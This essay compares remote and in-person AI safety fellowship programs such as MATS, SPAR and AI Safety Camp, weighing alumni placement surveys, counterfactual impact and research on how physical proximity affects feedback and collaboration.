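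No outside evaluation appears to have followed Arb's. One would now be feasible, because the ninth camp used the newer format, had more participants than the three camps Arb tracked combined, and ended more than two and a half years ago, which is longer than the gap between the sixth camp and Arb's report.

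## How remote programs compare with in-person cohorts

MATS reports that three-quarters of its alumni work in AI safety. The Kairos count and Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp are each about a tenth of that. The gap is poor evidence that meeting in person helps, because the programs admit very different people and define success differently. Comparing remote and on-site participants in the same program would be better evidence, but the closest case doesn't separate their results. Research on other workplaces suggests that newcomers get more feedback when they sit near their colleagues.

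### What MATS reports about its alumni

According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021. It doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage. In its call for applications to the ninth cohort, MATS gave a figure of 80% for people who had graduated before 2025. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that results have got worse, since recent alumni have had less time to find work.

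An older MATS survey, from 2024, received responses from 72 alumni of its first four programs, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers. The share among all alumni of those programs would be about 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and about 90% if they had all stayed.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. In an unsigned MATS analysis of 106 of those replies, the share of alumni working at AI safety organisations ranged from 50% to more than 80%, depending on the cohort. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

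The table in the same analysis gives much higher figures, from 83% to 100% by cohort and about 95% overall. It also implies that 81% of respondents worked at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI models. That is hard to believe, because in the call for its ninth cohort, MATS counted a little over 200 of its roughly 450 alumni at a long list of employers that included nonprofits and a government institute as well as the labs. The table probably includes more than current employers, or contains an error, so the range in the text is safer to use.

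Even that range partly describes people who had only recently left, since about a third of the 106 came from the summer 2025 cohort, whose main program ended that August.

The 2025 survey also asked how MATS had helped. The analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, but its own table has skills at the top:

| How MATS helped | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
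| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The conclusion depends on how the categories are grouped. Counting résumé and references together as credentials gives 51 mentions, and adding connections gives 75, more than twice the number for skills. No single category was mentioned more often than skills, though, and the combined totals count anyone who chose several of those answers more than once. Skills also came first in the 2024 survey, where 49% of alumni who described their progress in job applications said MATS had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise.

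The separate categories are more useful than the ranking for someone choosing between formats. A remote mentor can teach skills, write a reference and co-author a paper that the participant can list on a résumé, but it is harder to make professional connections beyond the project team from home.

### Why the placement rates can't be compared

The published rates for the programs measure different things:

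| Figure | Rate | What counts as success | Whose outcomes it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 | 75% | Working in AI alignment, transparency or security | Alumni, method not stated |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | Working on alignment, including independently | 72 alumni who replied |
| Kairos, 2026 | 7–8% | A full-time role at an organisation Kairos considers mission-aligned | Everyone trained so far |
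| Arb on AI Safety Camp | 5–10% | Becoming a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field | 101 tracked participants |

Kairos's definition would exclude the independent researchers who make up 29 percentage points of the 78%. Arb's definition is the strictest because Arb tried to exclude people who would have become researchers anyway, while the MATS rates include them.

The participants differ at least as much as the definitions. MATS selects for research skill, SPAR admits people with no research experience, and only MATS pays its participants to work full-time. Any of these differences could raise MATS's placement rate even if everyone worked remotely.

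When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience of AI safety research. If so, many of the accepted applicants would probably have done well without MATS. Kidd instead concluded that the rejected applicants often had no better option, and that fellows with research experience generally believed MATS had been much better than their alternatives. Both could be true, since a fellow might gain a great deal from MATS and still have found a job in the field without it.

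Some people also count towards the results of more than one program. Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to verify international agreements about AI, did research under one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS. Both programs can reasonably claim some credit for Cankaya's current job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

A program's placement rate can mislead because it includes people who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose an in-person program admits 100 people and 80 of them later work in AI safety, but 70 would have done so without the program. It has added 10 people to the field. Suppose a remote program also admits 100 people and 20 of them later work in AI safety, but only 5 would have done so without it. The remote program has added 15 people, even though its placement rate is a quarter of the in-person program's.

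The result reverses if only 40 of the 80 would have succeeded anyway, because the in-person program has then added 40 people and is far ahead. Its placement rate is 80% in both cases, so we would need data on similar people who didn't attend to know which case is true.

Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026, is the most recent comparison of the programs. It sorts the projects at MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and another fellowship, Pivotal, by research theme. This may help an applicant who cares about a particular topic, but the paper doesn't compare what happened to participants.

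### Remote participants within one program

Comparing people within one program would remove many of these differences. MATS came close to having the data in 2024, when 36 fellows extended their research by four months. About 45% worked from an office in London, 11% from one in Berkeley and 45% remotely. In its retrospective, MATS reports outcomes for the whole group but not by location.

The overall publication rate gives a very rough minimum for how many remote fellows published. MATS says that about 75% of the extension fellows published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. If that applies to all 36, about 27 published. Only about 20 worked from an office, so even if all of them published, at least about 7 of the 16 or so remote fellows must have too. The number could be anywhere from about 7 to 16.

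Splitting the career outcomes by location wouldn't have been very informative because the samples were so small. MATS followed up with 18 fellows about five months later. If eight of them had been remote, one more or one fewer having a job would have changed the remote employment rate by 12.5 percentage points. The survey at the end of the extension had only 16 replies, mostly from people based in London.

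The extension has other problems as a test. Fellows who worked remotely did so mainly for visa and personal reasons, and a visa problem can also keep someone out of a job in Berkeley. The office group did not always work in the office. Of those who signed up for the London space, only 58% used it regularly, and 17% used it little or not at all. Everyone had also taken part in the ten-week main program, so at best the extension could have shown whether people can carry on remotely after starting in person, whereas SPAR mentees have to start remotely.

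Some fellows told MATS that they felt isolated or missed the collaborative energy of the main program, and they suggested more group discussions and technical exchanges, especially for remote fellows. They advised future remote fellows to choose a location carefully and to consider at least visiting London or Berkeley. However, the extension also had less structure and less contact with mentors, so working remotely may not have been the main cause of the isolation.

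MATS's main program could provide a cleaner comparison. For summer 2026, MATS offered it in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference. For winter 2027, MATS still considers remote places for exceptional candidates. MATS scores its applicants, so it could compare remote and on-site fellows with similar scores, though it would have to account for the higher standard that remote candidates may have to meet.

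AI Safety Camp offers another possible comparison, because some of its early camps met in person and later ones ran online. Arb's assessment doesn't show which format worked better, because it tracked careers only from online camps and its survey got too few replies to split by format. Other things besides the format also changed between camps.

### Evidence from software engineers

The best evidence on learning at a distance comes from a large online retailer. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) studied how much feedback the company's software engineers gave each other. Before COVID, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked remotely, so the teams that had sat together lost much more proximity than the split teams.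 If sitting together had increased feedback, the gap in feedback between the two groups should have narrowed then.

Emanuel and colleagues analyzed about 174,000 comments that colleagues made on the code of 1,055 engineers. Before the closures, engineers on single-building teams received 23.9% more comments than those on two-building teams. Most of that advantage then disappeared, and the researchers estimate that losing proximity reduced feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per piece of code. The change came entirely from teammates' comments. Comments from other colleagues didn't shift in the same way, which makes it less likely that differences in the teams' work explain the result.

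New and young engineers lost the most feedback. Proximity had no detectable effect for engineers who were neither new nor young. Women lost more than men, partly because they asked fewer colleagues for comments when working remotely.

After the firm began asking engineers to come in three days a week, those whose teammates were in the same city also became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. This is a large effect, since only 3.5% of changes introduced such bugs. For engineers new to the firm, the difference was 2.7 points. The benefits also seemed to last, as engineers who had sat with their teams before the closures kept writing better code when everyone was at home.

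This took up senior engineers' time. Once they no longer sat near their teammates, their output rose by about 0.6 completed pieces of code a month relative to colleagues on two-building teams. The typical engineer completed about two a month.

Like the new engineers, SPAR mentees are inexperienced and need comments on technical work, so they would probably also get more feedback if they sat near their mentor. The 18.3% figure doesn't carry over, because the retailer's engineers worked together every day, often for more than a year, while a SPAR team has three months and usually meets weekly. Regular meetings may prevent some of the loss of feedback, since mentees don't have to wait for a chance conversation. But a mentee who works ten hours a week has fewer occasions to ask questions.

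Even in an in-person fellowship, some mentors work in a different city from their fellows. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, about the lower end of what a SPAR mentee gets. At the retailer, being a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as being several states apart, so a fellow whose mentor works elsewhere may gain more from the other fellows and the research manager than from easier access to the mentor.

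The retailer's experience also suggests a drawback to mixing formats. Teams there usually moved a whole meeting online if one member couldn't attend in person. Engineers in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback when even one teammate sat in another building. If fellowships work the same way, adding a remote fellow to a group could slightly reduce what its on-site fellows learn from each other.

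### Evidence from papers and patents

Distance may matter more for coming up with ideas than for carrying them out. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compares teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020.

Their measure of a breakthrough is based on how later work cites a paper. The paper counts as disruptive if later work cites it but not the sources it built on, since it seems to have replaced them, and as developing existing ideas if later work cites both. The score runs from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 is disruptive.

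| | Same city | More than 600 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive papers | 28% | 22% |
| Disruptive patents | 67% | 55% |

Most of this difference disappears in a fairer comparison. When Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and other factors, and compared the same people's work in different teams, the share of disruptive papers fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%, and the share of disruptive patents from 58.2% to 56.5%, relative declines of about 4% and 3%. Papers by distant teams received more citations on average in their first five years.

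The findings on how teams divide the work are more relevant to newcomers. Using contribution statements from almost 90,000 papers, Lin and colleagues found that the same scientist helped conceive the research 63% of the time when working in an on-site team and 51% when working in a remote one. In on-site teams, two co-authors were about equally likely to conceive the research together whether or not one was much better known. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33% for co-authors with equal citations to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many.

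A mentor and a mentee with no publications are close to that extreme. But SPAR mentors propose projects before mentees apply, so the mentee would usually contribute little to the original idea even if the team shared an office. The study also ends in 2020 and covers established scientific teams, whose members were mostly not on their first project. A small reduction in the chance of a breakthrough should matter little to someone who mainly wants to find out whether they can do research. It matters more for a later project where they are supposed to develop their own research agenda.

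### The case for each format

People who favor in-person programs mostly cite contact with other participants. MATS calls day-to-day interaction with the cohort and the wider field a core part of its program. In MATS's 2024 survey, 82% of alumni rated their peers as the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, and 63% had met a research collaborator. These figures come from people who attended in person, so they don't show how many collaborators the same people would have met online.

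Some of these contacts are hard to plan. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Founders need to know and trust each other, and at MATS they could watch each other's research progress without committing to anything. A remote mentee can get to know two or three teammates well, but is less likely to discover that someone on another project would make a good co-founder.

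Being on site should also help with references, since a researcher who sees someone work every day can describe that person in more detail. But three months on site with a mentor who is rarely there may be less useful than a weekly call with one who reads the mentee's code.

Proximity to employers is a limited advantage of in-person cohorts, because contacts can help people hear about jobs but don't create more vacancies. MATS's 2024 extension cohort visited Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows could pitch their projects to safety researchers. Yet MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and had done so within about five months. Three of the 18 people it followed up with were unemployed.

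The main advantage of remote programs is that many more people can take part. SPAR takes several times as many people per round as MATS, partly because it doesn't have to give each of them a desk, a bed or a stipend. Remote work may also attract mentors who would be unwilling to supervise anyone in person. Senior engineers at one retailer got more of their own work done at a distance, and safety researchers may well expect the same for themselves.

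People who can't move must choose between a remote project and no project, even if they might learn more in Berkeley. People who could move can use a part-time project to test whether they like research before they resign and relocate. If they spend ten hours a week on it for three months and dislike it, they have lost about 130 hours but still have their job.

Kairos, which runs SPAR, now puts more weight on meeting in person. After taking over the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops on careers in AI safety and biosecurity, Kairos wrote that short in-person workshops seemed to be the best intervention it knew of for moving people already familiar with AI safety into full-time work. It could have made that claim for SPAR instead, but it also runs the workshops and was hiring staff to expand them at the time. It published no conversion rates, and people who travel to a careers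 workshop may already be close to changing jobs.

A workshop also serves a different purpose from a mentored project. It may persuade someone to apply for full-time roles, but a few days is too short to complete a study or for a mentor to judge how someone does research. Kairos expected to run six workshops between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. Someone who can't leave home for three months could do a SPAR project and then attend a short workshop, which would provide some of the personal contact that remote programs lack and require only a few days away.
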